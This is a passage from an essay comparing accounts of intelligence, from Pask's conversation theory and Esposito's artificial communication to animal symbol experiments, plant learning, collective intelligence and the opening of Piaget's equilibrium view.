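Suppose Ana is teaching Ben about circles. She fixes the point of her compasses on the paper and turns the pencil round it. Ben says a circle consists of all the points the same distance from the middle. When she asks how that follows from the compasses, he says their width stays the same as the pencil turns, and the paper is flat. Then she asks him to teach her to draw a circle on a beach. He tells her to push a peg into the sand, tie a string to it and walk round with a stick at the other end, keeping the string tight. She asks what would happen if the string wound round the peg. He says it would get shorter, so she would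 draw a spiral. Ben has rebuilt the topic from materials Ana never mentioned, and an observer can ascribe intelligence to the conversation.

In another version, Ben gives the same definition in the same words. When Ana asks how it follows from the compasses, he repeats it. When she asks him to draw a circle on the beach, he says he can't, because he has no compasses. His definition is still correct, and he would have passed a test that asked only for it, but the dialogue shows no understanding. This doesn't mean that Ben is stupid, since he might do well the next day with a teacher who began with bicycle wheels.

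Pask also had an account of what it is for two people to mean the same thing. In Pangaro's summary, one participant might build the idea of a circle from a compass and a plane, while another builds it from two other topics (a cylinder and a straight cut across it would do). They reach agreement over an understanding when each can follow both derivations. They still share only part of what each knows, because each has experiences of circles that the other lacks.

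In experiments of the early 1970s, Pask and his colleague Bernard Scott had students learn an invented classification of Martian animals and teach it back. Some students worked through it step by step, and others began with an overall picture. Pask and Scott then taught them a second classification, and the students whose lesson suited their approach learned far more than the others. One would expect this if understanding belonged to the conversation between learner and teacher. But a defender of the goal-based account can explain it just as well by saying that the same ability succeeds more often in a favourable environment.

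Pask's definition leaves the ascription of intelligence to an observer, but it need not be mere projection, because the observer can be wrong about a conversation. Ana's next question, for example, may expose a gap that nobody had noticed. The definition also allows for machines. Pask drew the exchange between a human designer and a design computer as two nearly symmetrical halves, with goals and learning on both sides. (Pangaro has every conversation start with some sort of goal, so whether the account does without goals is a separate question.) Chatbots can now explain a circle, derive it in several ways and correct a pupil who gets the spiral wrong, so many of their conversations would probably pass the test. Their weights don't change during a conversation, but a conversation needs to change only one of the participants.

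### Communication without shared thoughts

*Artificial Communication?* (Esposito, 2017) builds on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. For Luhmann, a communication is a single event with three parts, each of which he called a selection because it could have turned out differently. Most theories treat communication as a transfer of some of the speaker's thoughts to the listener, but Luhmann held that no thoughts are transferred.

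- Information is what someone learns from the event, out of everything that might have been the case.
- Utterance is the act of conveying it. The speaker could have put it another way or kept quiet.
- Understanding is the receiver's part. The receiver takes the behaviour as an utterance and draws some information from it.

Suppose a dinner guest looks at the clock and says, "It's half past eleven." The host takes this as a hint and fetches the guest's coat. The guest may only have been surprised by the time, but communication has still taken place, and what happens next follows from how the host understood the remark. Esposito gives the example of someone who waves away a fly, while a person across the street takes it for a goodbye. In another example, a reader mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and publishes an interpretation of it. Other critics may write articles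 in reply, regardless of what Montale had in mind.

Communication requires more than getting information from something. A geologist learns a great deal from layers of rock, and people learn the time from a watch, but they don't suppose that the rock or the watch means to tell them anything. The geologist's students, however, can communicate about the rock with her or with the author of a textbook.

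Esposito still holds that communication needs minds. A book that nobody reads communicates nothing, and an utterance counts as one only if someone pays attention. But participants' thoughts remain their own, and two readers of the same page will draw different information from it. Luhmann's "understanding" therefore requires far less than Pask's. The host who fetches the coat has understood in Luhmann's sense even if he has completely misread his guest, and no teachback will follow.

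Communication also requires what sociologists call double contingency, which separates it from watching other people. Something is contingent if it could have been otherwise. In communication, each side decides what to do in view of what the other may decide, and both know this. Two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor are in this position when each waits to see which way the other will step.

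### How a machine can take part

The difficulty for Esposito is that a program has no view of its user and makes no free decisions. She approaches it through Luhmann's own card index, which he described, partly as a joke, as a partner in communication. Over decades he had filled it with notes that referred to one another. When he looked something up, the references led him to combinations he had never written down or thought of. Esposito accepts this as a kind of communication because the answer was a surprise and did not exist before the query. Merely getting back an old note would not have counted, since she holds that people don't communicate with themselves when they go over their own thoughts.

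Children treat a robotic toy as a partner because it reacts to them, but they find in it only their own contribution from another angle, as in a mirror. A search engine shows its users something that other people have contributed. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, ignored a web page's content. It counted the links to the page and gave more weight to links from pages that had many links themselves, so a page could rank highly through a large number of ordinary links or a few important ones. The choices of millions of people who had made links determined the order. The answer to a user's query draws on all those choices, though none of those people had that query in mind. Esposito calls this virtual double contingency, in which the user faces other people's unpredictability although the program has none of its own.

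In 2017 Esposito left open whether such exchanges are communication or need a new concept. Her 2022 book, *Artificial Communication*, dropped the question mark from the title, and her article on ChatGPT and similar systems, *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, states that the user communicates with the algorithm. People contribute at three stages: they write the training texts, help tune the system's behaviour, and react to its answers. The system finds regularities in this material and produces a reply to fit the request. Users then make their own information out of the reply, as they would with a human author, whose thoughts they can't see either. On this account, the machine can produce contributions from which people get something new and relevant without understanding anything itself.

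Esposito adds that nobody knows what intelligence is, but that scholars know a good deal about how communication changed with writing, print and broadcasting. This is a good reason for a sociologist to study chatbots as a new medium, but it doesn't show that they lack intelligence, because a thing can have a property that nobody has defined.

Her claim that the programs understand nothing also needs more support. She points out that machine translation improved when programmers stopped supplying grammatical rules, and that neither the programs nor their programmers need to know Chinese. But a system may learn for itself what its programmers no longer supply. The experiments that recovered a rough map of a grid from a language model's activations suggest that such systems can form some internal picture of what a text describes, though it is unclear how much they use it. Luhmann's theory doesn't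 depend on whether the programs understand, since it would also allow a machine that understood to take part in communication.

### Chimpanzees asking for tools

Communication can replace problem solving as the mark of intelligence, or as the better description of machines, only if the two differ. Researchers who worked with animals in the late 1970s faced the problem of distinguishing the two.

Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen taught two chimpanzees to use a keyboard of graphic symbols (*Linguistically mediated tool use and exchange by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, 1978). One chimpanzee needed a tool to get at some food, and the other had six different tools. The first asked for a tool by its symbol, the second handed it over, and they shared the food. They could also swap roles. They exchanged the correct tool 92 per cent of the time, even with no human in the room. When the researchers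 switched off the keyboards, the chimpanzees could still see and hear each other and gesture, but their accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than chance.

Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues concluded that their chimpanzees grasped the communicative function of the symbols. They doubted that Sarah, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist David Premack had trained with plastic tokens, had done so, since she might simply have been solving a set of problems.

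Jonathan Bennett, whose test for attributing goals involved unifying many different actions, admired the experiment but asked what this contrast meant. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978), he points out that the chimpanzees' messages work like requests or commands, because they aim to get something done. He asks why we should not then say that any animal acting for a purpose is commanding the universe to produce the result. A chimpanzee who pokes a stick into a tube would be telling the tube to give up its food, and all practical problem solving would be communication.

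The obvious answer is that a tube can't feel or perceive anything, so it isn't a partner. Bennett agrees, but wants to know why that should matter. He suggests that communicators try to make the other party believe something. On this view, "Hand me the stick" amounts to "I want you to hand me the stick", and the speaker wants the hearer to believe that she wants it. This separates communication from poking a tube, but it asks a great deal of a chimpanzee, who must have a belief about another's belief about a desire. Bennett thought the experiment did nothing to show that the chimpanzees had any such belief. He proposed situations in which a chimpanzee's best move would depend on what a partner was going to do, so that her own choice revealed what she expected. (The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes predicting others central to intelligence itself.)

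The chimpanzee researchers themselves had not clearly separated communication from problem solving. When Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen (1980) reprinted the paper in a book under the same title, they opened it with a paraphrase of the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, which describes the basic situation of language as one in which A gets B to do something that is useful to A but impossible for A alone. On that description, communication is a way of solving problems.

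### Jack and Jill

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and two younger colleagues used pigeons to make a similar objection. Epstein (1981) writes in *On Pigeons and People* that they disliked how the chimpanzee researchers explained their results by intentions and knowledge instead of training. They copied a companion experiment in which one chimpanzee told another the name of some hidden food.

*Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* (Epstein, Lanza and Skinner, 1980) describes an experiment with two birds, Jack and Jill, on either side of a clear partition. Both were male, and their names come from a story of Bloomfield's in which Jill asks Jack to get her an apple. A red, green or yellow light was hidden behind a curtain on Jill's side. Jack first pecked a key marked "What color?". Jill put her head through the curtain, looked at the light, and pecked the R, G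 or Y key, which lit up. Jack then pecked a "Thank you" key, which gave Jill some grain, and pecked the matching colour on his own keyboard, which gave him some too.

The birds had trained separately for five weeks. Jill had learned to name colours, and then to look for them as the experimenters moved the lights deeper into a recess and gradually covered it. Jack had learned to match letters to colours, then to ask for a letter, then to reward Jill before answering. In their first session together they got more than half the trials right, compared with the 11 per cent expected from pecking letters and colours at random. After five days of living together in the chamber, they got more than 90 per cent right. In a control session of 135 trials, the experimenters covered Jill's letters.

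| Experiment | Choices | Accuracy with symbols | Accuracy without symbols | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and tools | 6 tools | 92% | 10% | 17% |
| Pigeons and colours | 3 colours | Over 90% | 30% | 33% |

Epstein and colleagues first describe the exchange as a natural conversation in which Jack asks for information and thanks Jill for it. At the end they describe it again without such words. In this version, Jack pecked "What color?" because doing so had regularly led to a lit letter, and when a letter was lit, two more pecks had brought food. Jill pecked a letter because that had brought food when the question was lit. They say a similar account would cover the chimpanzees and human language.

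The last claim goes far beyond the evidence from two pigeons and three colours. Still, the table shows why the chimpanzee results could not settle whether either animal took the other to be telling it something. Accuracy that was high with the symbols and fell sharply without them proves only that the symbols carried the information.

Two follow-ups make the pigeons look even more like problem solvers. Epstein trained each bird in both roles, then removed the partition and left a bird alone with both keyboards. Within about twenty minutes, it was checking the hidden colour, pecking the matching letter, walking across the chamber, looking back at the letter and then pecking the colour, although it did not need to peck the letter. The birds were using the letter as a reminder: they stopped pecking it when the experimenters removed the curtain, and started again when the curtain returned or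 when they had to wait before answering. Lanza, Starr and Skinner (1982), in *“Lying” in the pigeon*, rewarded reports of red more generously than reports of yellow or green, and for a time both birds reported other colours as red.

Pask and Luhmann can each explain what the pigeons lacked, which the chimpanzee researchers could not do. Pask's test requires a derivation and a teachback. Jill had no way to explain why G goes with green, so she would have failed it, as the second Ben did. For Luhmann, Jack would have had to treat the lit letter as something Jill chose to tell him, whereas the training account requires only a light that comes on before food. Both theories can therefore distinguish communication from two animals using symbols to solve a problem together, but only by appealing to understanding or the attribution of an utterance, and neither is easy to observe in an animal.

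### Readers who supply the mind

People attribute intelligence to language models too easily, and the linguist Emily Bender bases an objection on this. She and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

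The octopus does well while A chats about the sunset. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, it can reply with the kind of praise B gave new inventions, which may satisfy A. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks and can't help. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier replies had no meaning of their own either, and that A made sense of them as people do with any fluent text, by imagining someone who meant it. Bender kept to this view as the models improved, including in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna.

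Pask's best reply is that his observer need not trust A's impression. Praise for a catapult shows no understanding in his sense, because it neither explains the catapult nor derives it from anything. Teachback consists of questions like those about the bear, or about why one arm of the catapult has to be longer. The reader can charitably fill in a vague reply, but it is much harder for her to fill in a correct derivation that she didn't know. Bender can answer that the octopus may have read a great many messages about levers. But as a system handles a wider range of questions, it becomes less plausible that the reader is supplying most of the meaning.

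Esposito can accept nearly everything in the story. She agrees that the machine grasps no content and that the user produces the information, and she wrote in 2017 that an algorithm only gives an answer that "may become intelligent for the user". She and Bender disagree about whether this counts as communication. For Bender and Koller, communication requires a speaker who intends to convey something. For Luhmann, it is enough that the receiver assumes there is such a speaker, and the consequences follow whether or not the receiver is right. But Esposito's users often know that no one is there, so she needs her virtual double contingency to explain why talking to a chatbot still differs from reading tea leaves, which also prompt people to produce information of their own. In her account, the chatbot's reply, unlike the pattern of the leaves, depends on the particular question and on what countless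 other people have written.

### Answers that don't depend on the reader

Whether an answer to a mathematical problem is correct does not depend on who reads it or how charitably. FrontierMath, a collection of problems by mathematicians that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, has definite answers that a program can check. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its hardest tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems from that tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Taking part in conversation does not explain this success either, since many people converse well but could not solve any of the problems.

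Esposito comes closest to this objection when she discusses AlphaGo. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was one that no expert expected, and it helped the program win. Players studied the move and changed how they thought about the game, and in the fourth game Lee found an equally unlikely move and won. For Esposito, the important result is that people learned something from the machine that nobody had known. She writes that the algorithm only learns to work better and does not become more intelligent.

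A defender of the goal-based account would say that becoming more intelligent means learning to work better across enough different tasks. Esposito also understates what AlphaGo did. She says that it does not plan in response to the opponent's moves, but it searched through possible moves and likely replies before it chose. She adds that no algorithm can produce possibilities that are not implicit in its data. This sets no useful limit in mathematics, where every theorem is implicit in the axioms and the difficulty is finding a proof.

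Her best reply is to give up the claim that intelligence isn't involved and keep the rest. A theory of communication doesn't have to explain how a system finds an answer, any more than a history of printing has to explain how Newton found his. It can still explain what happens when mathematicians read the answer, argue about it and use it in their own work. Her account would then supplement the goal-based account rather than replace it.

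Pask has more at stake, because he did offer a definition. He could say that a bare number, however hard to find, shows no more understanding than the second Ben's definition, and that a system counts as intelligent only when it can explain the solution, derive it from other results and cope with questions about it. Examiners apply a similar standard to a student who hands in a perfect answer with no working. Pask allowed several participants in one head, so someone who solves a problem alone and tells no one can still qualify. A mathematician who proposes a step, objects to it and repairs it is holding a conversation, and so perhaps is a language model that writes out its reasoning and corrects itself. But "conversation" then covers most of what other people call thinking, and the definition seems to exclude only very quick or very mechanical solutions.

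Bennett raised another doubt in his commentary on the zoologist Donald Griffin. Griffin had imagined two planes, one with a suicide pilot and one with a heat-seeking device, and suggested that an exchange of messages could convince us that one of them had a conscious pilot. Bennett replied that the messages are incidental. The exchange impresses us because it suggests that the pilot could respond suitably to an enormous range of inputs, and what matters most is whether he can adapt and learn. Conversation would then be a convenient way to test a system in many different situations, and the results would be evidence about the system. Pask would have to answer that a conversation does something that a list of test questions can't. Ben's string and peg changed what Ana knew about circles, and her question about the winding string came from what he had just taught her.

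## Intelligence as relation

The relational account holds that intelligence lies in how a living or social system connects with others and its surroundings, not inside an individual. It extends Pask's idea that intelligence lies in a conversation rather than in either speaker to connections without speech, such as those between a plant and its neighbours or an ant and its colony.

"Intelligence as relation" covers three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others. The ecological claim is that every living thing is intelligent to the extent that it copes with its surroundings, including other living things. The social claim is that minds grew by modelling other minds, and that intelligence increases when separate systems join into larger wholes. The kinship claim is about what people owe to the beings they are related to, and some Indigenous writers think these beings may include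 machines.

### Bacteria, trees and gibbons

Big Think's *The case for expanding the definition of intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability of a system, whether a cell, a plant, a mind or a civilisation, to perceive, adapt, relate and react within its context so as to remain viable. The definition came from a week of discussion among a group that included a neuroscientist, a plant biologist, an astrobiologist and a philosopher. They were the first guests of the Island of Knowledge, a think tank in Tuscany that the physicist Marcelo Gleiser, who wrote the article, opened with two colleagues in autumn 2024.

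Gleiser's argument begins with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food. It moves in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction, and it tumbles less often while the food around it is getting more concentrated. Gleiser reasons that if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, finding food in this way shows some, so intelligence can't require neurons. (McFarland would probably have put the bacterium with his maggot, which gets away from a lamp without representing a dark place.)

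This argument starts from the definition that Gleiser wants to replace, and it supports applying that definition broadly just as well. To reach his own definition, he also has to identify what all living problem solvers have in common. He concludes that it is their ability to connect with their surroundings, find nourishment and protect themselves, alone or together. Someone else could look at the same creatures and conclude that they share the ability to solve problems.

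He also mentions forest trees that seem to send resources to neighbours under stress through a network of fungi. Justine Karst and two colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and found too little evidence from real forests to support the popular version of this claim.

The artist James Bridle goes further than Gleiser and holds that intelligence arises between beings. For Bridle, intelligence is something one does, and it matters where one does it, with what kind of body and in connection with whom. Popova quotes the main passages in *Ways of Being*, an essay on Bridle's book of the same name.

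Bridle gives the example of gibbons, which for years did badly in tests where an animal had to pull a string to get food. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck pointed out that the strings lay flat on the floor, where a gibbon can hardly pick them up, because its long, hooked fingers are adapted to swinging from branches. When he raised the strings to shoulder height, his gibbons solved the problems almost at once. Bridle infers that intelligence is something to recognise rather than to test. But Beck found out what gibbons could do by testing them, so his experiment is a better argument for designing tests around an animal's body than for giving up tests.

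### Peas in a maze

The biologist Monica Gagliano, whose work Gleiser cites as evidence that plants learn, was one of the guests in Tuscany. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) asked whether pea seedlings could learn the way Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food.

Each of 45 seedlings grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew into one arm for ninety minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on and stayed on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for the others. The researchers kept switching the fan and light between arms, so only the fan's position indicated where the light would be.

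On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that the learned association would lead the seedlings into one arm and their ordinary tendency to grow towards the last light would lead them into the other. Sixty-two per cent of the seedlings trained with fan and light together grew towards the fan, and 69 per cent of those trained with fan and light apart grew away from it. All 19 seedlings that got no fan grew towards the last light.

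Of the 26 seedlings, 17 grew where the association would have led them. If the fan had merely disrupted their growth towards the light, so that each seedling took an arm at random, at least 17 would still have taken the predicted arm about one time in twelve. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the fan changed what the seedlings did than that they had learned what it signalled. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, most of one group again followed the fan, but the researchers thought this happened only because that group was trained during the plants' daytime. In two groups trained at other points in their daily cycle, only 47 and 20 per cent followed it.

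Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the first experiment on a larger scale. The main comparison included 203 plants, and an observer who had no other part in the experiment recorded which way each had grown. Markel also tested whether a fan disrupts growth after the light has moved about, and found no significant effect. Training made no significant difference either. But the plants that got no fan were only slightly inclined to grow towards the light's last position, whereas all of Gagliano's had done so. Markel also excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

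In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's replication could not have worked. Pavlov's method needs a stimulus that always produces the response, as food makes a dog salivate, and the light in Markel's cabinet did not. They suspected that stray light from neighbouring mazes had interfered, since Markel's mazes stood closer together than theirs. Markel answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that each plant got most of its light from the lamp in its own maze. Markel found the original result surprising, because other experimenters shine a light from one side for three to twenty-four hours to make seedlings bend, whereas Gagliano's had all responded to a single hour of light from above, after earlier sessions on the other side.

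Markel's laboratory followed the published instructions with a closely related variety of pea, but could not get even the basic response to light on which the original result depends. The experiment therefore can't show that peas don't learn by association, and Markel doesn't claim that it does. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier experiments on plant learning, mostly from the 1960s, which found some positive results but none that anyone had replicated.

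If peas do learn, learning doesn't need neurons. Defenders of the goal-based account could welcome this, since their definitions don't mention neurons. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* argues that most disputes about plant intelligence are more about words than facts. When something wounds one leaf of thale cress, a small relative of mustard, waves of calcium travel to distant parts of the plant and set off defences there. Botanists agree that this happens but disagree about whether to call it cognition. The pea case is unusual because the facts are in doubt too.

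### Minds that model other minds

Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, makes the social claim in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In an essay about the book, he contrasts modelling a rock with modelling another mind (Agüera y Arcas, 2025). Unlike a rock, which stays the same whatever anyone expects of it, another mind forms expectations in return. Suppose two friends lose each other in a market and have no phones. One thinks of going to the fountain where they arrived. She will find her friend there only if he goes too, and he will go only if he expects her to, so she has to model his model of her.

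He thinks this kind of problem made brains grow. Some lineages of bats, birds, whales, dolphins and primates evolved much larger brains, which he attributes to the demands of living in bigger and more complicated groups. Animals that can model one another can teach, negotiate and divide up work, but they can also deceive. He guesses that cooperation mattered more than deception, because it benefits the group as well as the individuals, and evolution can favour successful groups.

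The evidence on brain size is more mixed than this suggests. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and two colleagues compared more than 140 species of primates and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Fruit-eaters tended to have larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and gives more energy. Octopuses, which Bridle admires, mostly live alone. Modelling other minds may well have driven the growth of some brains, but it can't be the only way animals evolved intelligence.

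The other half of the social claim is that intelligence increases as systems merge. The cells of animals and plants arose when one microbe took in another, and termites can eat wood only because organisms in their gut digest it. According to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Agüera y Arcas argues in the book that such partners have to model each other, and that they can compute in parallel when they merge. He finds the same pattern in AI. Engineers now build many large models from specialised parts called experts, and a model trained as a single unit may develop specialised parts on its own.

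His team also ran an experiment on how such systems begin, described in Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). They let random strings of code interact in a programming language with only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs appeared that could copy themselves, and these became more complex. Agüera y Arcas says in Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that purpose emerges this way because whatever copies itself persists. The experiment strikingly demonstrates that order can arise from random code, but it gives less support to his view of intelligence, since a program can copy itself without modelling or predicting anything.

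Agüera y Arcas ties intelligence to predicting the parts of the world that matter to a system's future and that its own actions can change. A program that forecasts rain perfectly but can do nothing to avoid getting wet would not qualify. People often take prediction itself to be the centre of his view. MIT's Poggio Lab, for instance, introduced the book as an argument that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. In a conversation with the theorist Benjamin Bratton, Agüera y Arcas conceded that he might not have been explicit enough. The narrower definition is more plausible, but it is also closer to the goal-based account, because some things can matter more than others to a system only if some futures are better for it. He told Crockett that intelligent systems predict in order to get on better and persist through time, which at least sounds like a goal.

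### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

If intelligence increases when individuals join together, it should be measurable in groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In statistics, what the tests have in common is called a general factor, and IQ tests mainly measure this factor in individuals. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

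In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a similar range of tasks and an architectural design exercise. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

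The factor also predicted success at draughts, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average IQ of the members predicted it much less well, at 0.18, which could easily have been chance. Across both studies, average IQ had a correlation of only 0.15 with *c*. Three other things went with a high *c*:

- The members were good at judging people's emotions from photographs of their eyes (0.26).
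- They took turns in speaking more equally. The more a few people dominated, the lower the group scored (−0.41).
- More of them were women (0.23), largely because the women did better on the test with the photographs.

These results fit the social claim well, since modelling other minds seems to have mattered more than individual ability. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* strengthens the case, because the photograph test predicted *c* equally well in groups that communicated only by typing and could not see each other's faces. But the test is crude, and *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that many people score near the top of it, so it may not distinguish between them well.

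Later research has left the role of individual ability unsettled. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) attributed group performance mainly to members' IQ. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, appeared in 2021: *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues) and *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester). *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reported on 85 students who had taken a different set of tests.

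| Study | Groups | General factor | Members' own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 | Yes | Correlation of 0.15 with *c* |
| Bates and Gupta | 106 | Yes | Accounts for about 80% of the differences between groups |
| Riedl and colleagues | 1,356 | Yes | Matters less than how the group works together |
| Rowe and colleagues (2021) | 857 | Possibly; correlation of 0.26 with later tasks | Correlation of 0.06 with later tasks, from 366 of the groups |
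| Rowe and colleagues (2024) | 29 | No, two factors | Predicted grades for group assignments, as the group scores did |

A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between groups, so the gap between Woolley's result and Bates and Gupta's is very large. The largest meta-analysis can't resolve the disagreement because, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, Riedl and Woolley's team pooled 22 studies that were all its own. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed.

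Their own figure of 0.06 for individual IQ is no more reliable, since it rests on five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance at 0.28. Collective intelligence may not be a single factor either. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) report in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* that results from 1,356 groups fit a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning. How people work together probably affects what a group can do, but nobody yet knows how much it adds to the members' individual abilities.

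All these researchers score a group by its success at tasks. Woolley and colleagues define collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. This is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition, with a group in place of the agent. Somebody else chose the tasks, and the draughts program had a fixed rule for who had won. The studies are a good reason to stop assuming that the agent must be one person, but not to stop defining intelligence by what an agent achieves.

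### If everything alive is intelligent

A definition of intelligence that covers every living thing doesn't seem to distinguish one from another. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that a living system has to be intelligent, and Bridle writes that everything is intelligent. If so, someone who knows that an animal is alive learns nothing more by being told that it is intelligent.

Gleiser replies that living things differ in their degree of intelligence rather than in kind, and Bridle replies that widening the definition of intelligence does not make the word meaningless. They are right that a concept can apply to everything and still be useful. Everything has a temperature, for example, but a nurse still learns something by taking a patient's temperature. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives every agent a score, including one that acts at random.

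But temperature has a scale, and so does universal intelligence, whatever its faults. The Island of Knowledge definition lists four abilities without explaining how to compare two creatures that are good at different ones. A lichen, which is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, can live on bare rock for centuries, so it seems better than a crow at relating and remaining viable. The crow lives for only a decade or two but can learn to use a stick to get food, so it seems better at perceiving and adapting. If viability determines the ranking, bacteria probably rank above both, as Legg and Hutter noticed when they considered survival as a measure. Gleiser thinks neurons allow higher levels of intelligence, which is hard to explain by viability but easy to explain if he is still thinking of flexible problem solving.

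Agüera y Arcas avoids this difficulty by denying that intelligence is a single quantity, since people are often brilliant at one thing and poor at another. This view is sensible, but it still requires a scale for each ability, just as comparing athletes event by event requires a scale for each event. Bridle, who prefers recognition to testing, has a harder problem, because people sometimes misjudge intelligence. For example, customers who lost at noughts and crosses to a chicken mistook it for a clever opponent.

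Gleiser concludes from the definition that human civilisation is not acting intelligently, because it puts individual success ahead of the well-being of all life. That conclusion depends on which system he is judging. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, but they stayed viable themselves and their descendants are still flourishing. Gleiser can answer that humans, unlike cyanobacteria, are endangering themselves. That is a strong point, but a defender of the goal-based account would make it too, since destroying what we depend on makes almost any goal harder to achieve.

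### What intelligence is and what it grows from

The relational account may describe the conditions under which intelligence develops rather than what intelligence is. Few people would deny that human intelligence needs other people to develop. Children who grow up with nobody to talk to don't acquire a language, and they miss most of what language makes possible. But intelligence could still belong to the individual, just as strength belongs to the person who exercised, even though muscles need exercise to develop.

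A mathematician could spend a year alone on an island and prove a theorem. A supporter of the relational account can say that she still relies on other people, because they invented her notation and she checks each step against objections she has learned to expect from her colleagues. This explains much of where her ability came from, but not why she can prove the theorem when a friend with the same teachers and colleagues can't. Woolley and colleagues found a small difference of this kind among 63 people who did the architectural exercise alone. Those with higher IQs tended to do better (a correlation of 0.33).

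Beck's gibbons succeeded when the strings were raised, which changed the relation between the animal and its task. It is more natural to say that the old test had hidden an ability they already had than to say that moving the strings made them more intelligent. Similarly, solubility in water is a property of salt, even when the salt is in oil and doesn't dissolve.

Groups are a better case for the relational account. When a group breaks up, no member takes its way of working home. If *c* is real and is more than the members' IQ, it consists partly of relations between them. Those relations are inside the group, however, just as the connections between neurons are inside a brain. A system's intelligence can depend on how its parts relate to one another without lying in how the whole relates to anything else. The phrase "societies all the way down", on which Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agreed,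 fits this reading, in which an intelligent system always turns out to have smaller cooperating systems inside it. (Simondon, who saw individuals as temporary results of a process, would doubt that the line between inside and outside is ever final.)

### Machines as kin

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions in which people have relatives among animals, plants, winds and stones. They object to putting humans at the centre of discussions about AI and propose a wider circle of relationships that could include machines. They do not try to define intelligence, but ask how people and machines might treat each other with respect, instead of people treating machines as tools or slaves.

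The answer to this question doesn't depend on test results. A newborn baby can't solve a puzzle and a grandfather with dementia may no longer be able to, but their relatives owe them no less because of that. So evidence about whether a machine understands anything or can solve hard problems would neither establish nor refute the kinship claim. For the same reason, the claim can't support a relational definition of intelligence. Someone could accept every obligation that Lewis and his co-authors propose and still define intelligence as Legg and Hutter do.

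A critic may worry that the companies that own the best-known AI systems could profit from such obligations if customers felt they owed a chatbot loyalty. In her part of the essay, Kite points to different obligations. In Lakota thought stones can have a kind of agency, and she reminds readers that computers consist of metals and minerals dug out of the ground. For her, a relationship with an AI system is also a relationship with the mines and the land that its materials came from.

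## Intelligence as restoring balance, in Piaget and Ashby

A hungry animal is out of balance with its surroundings until it finds food, and a child who can't make sense of something is out of balance in a less obvious way. The equilibrium account holds that intelligence is the process by which a system restores or improves this balance. Legg and Hutter read adjustment to an environment as the pursuit of a goal. Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who studied how children come to reason, and W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, explained adjustment by the loss and recovery of balance instead. Piaget described the process in children, and Ashby built a machine that carries it out. (Later versions of the account deal with skilled movement, in Merleau-Ponty's idea of maximal grip, and with prediction in the brain, in the free energy principle.)

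### Piaget's definition

In *The Psychology of Intelligence*, Piaget holds that all behaviour starts with a need. People act only when something has upset the balance between them and their surroundings, and what they do tends to restore it. Piaget defined intelligence as the state of equilibrium towards which all these successive adaptations tend, in a passage that Xu (2023) quotes in *Piaget's Theory of Intelligence*. The definition covers an infant's first movements as well as abstract thought, but thought deals with things much further away in space and time. A baby grasps what is in front of her, while a farmer stores potatoes in autumn to prevent hunger in winter.

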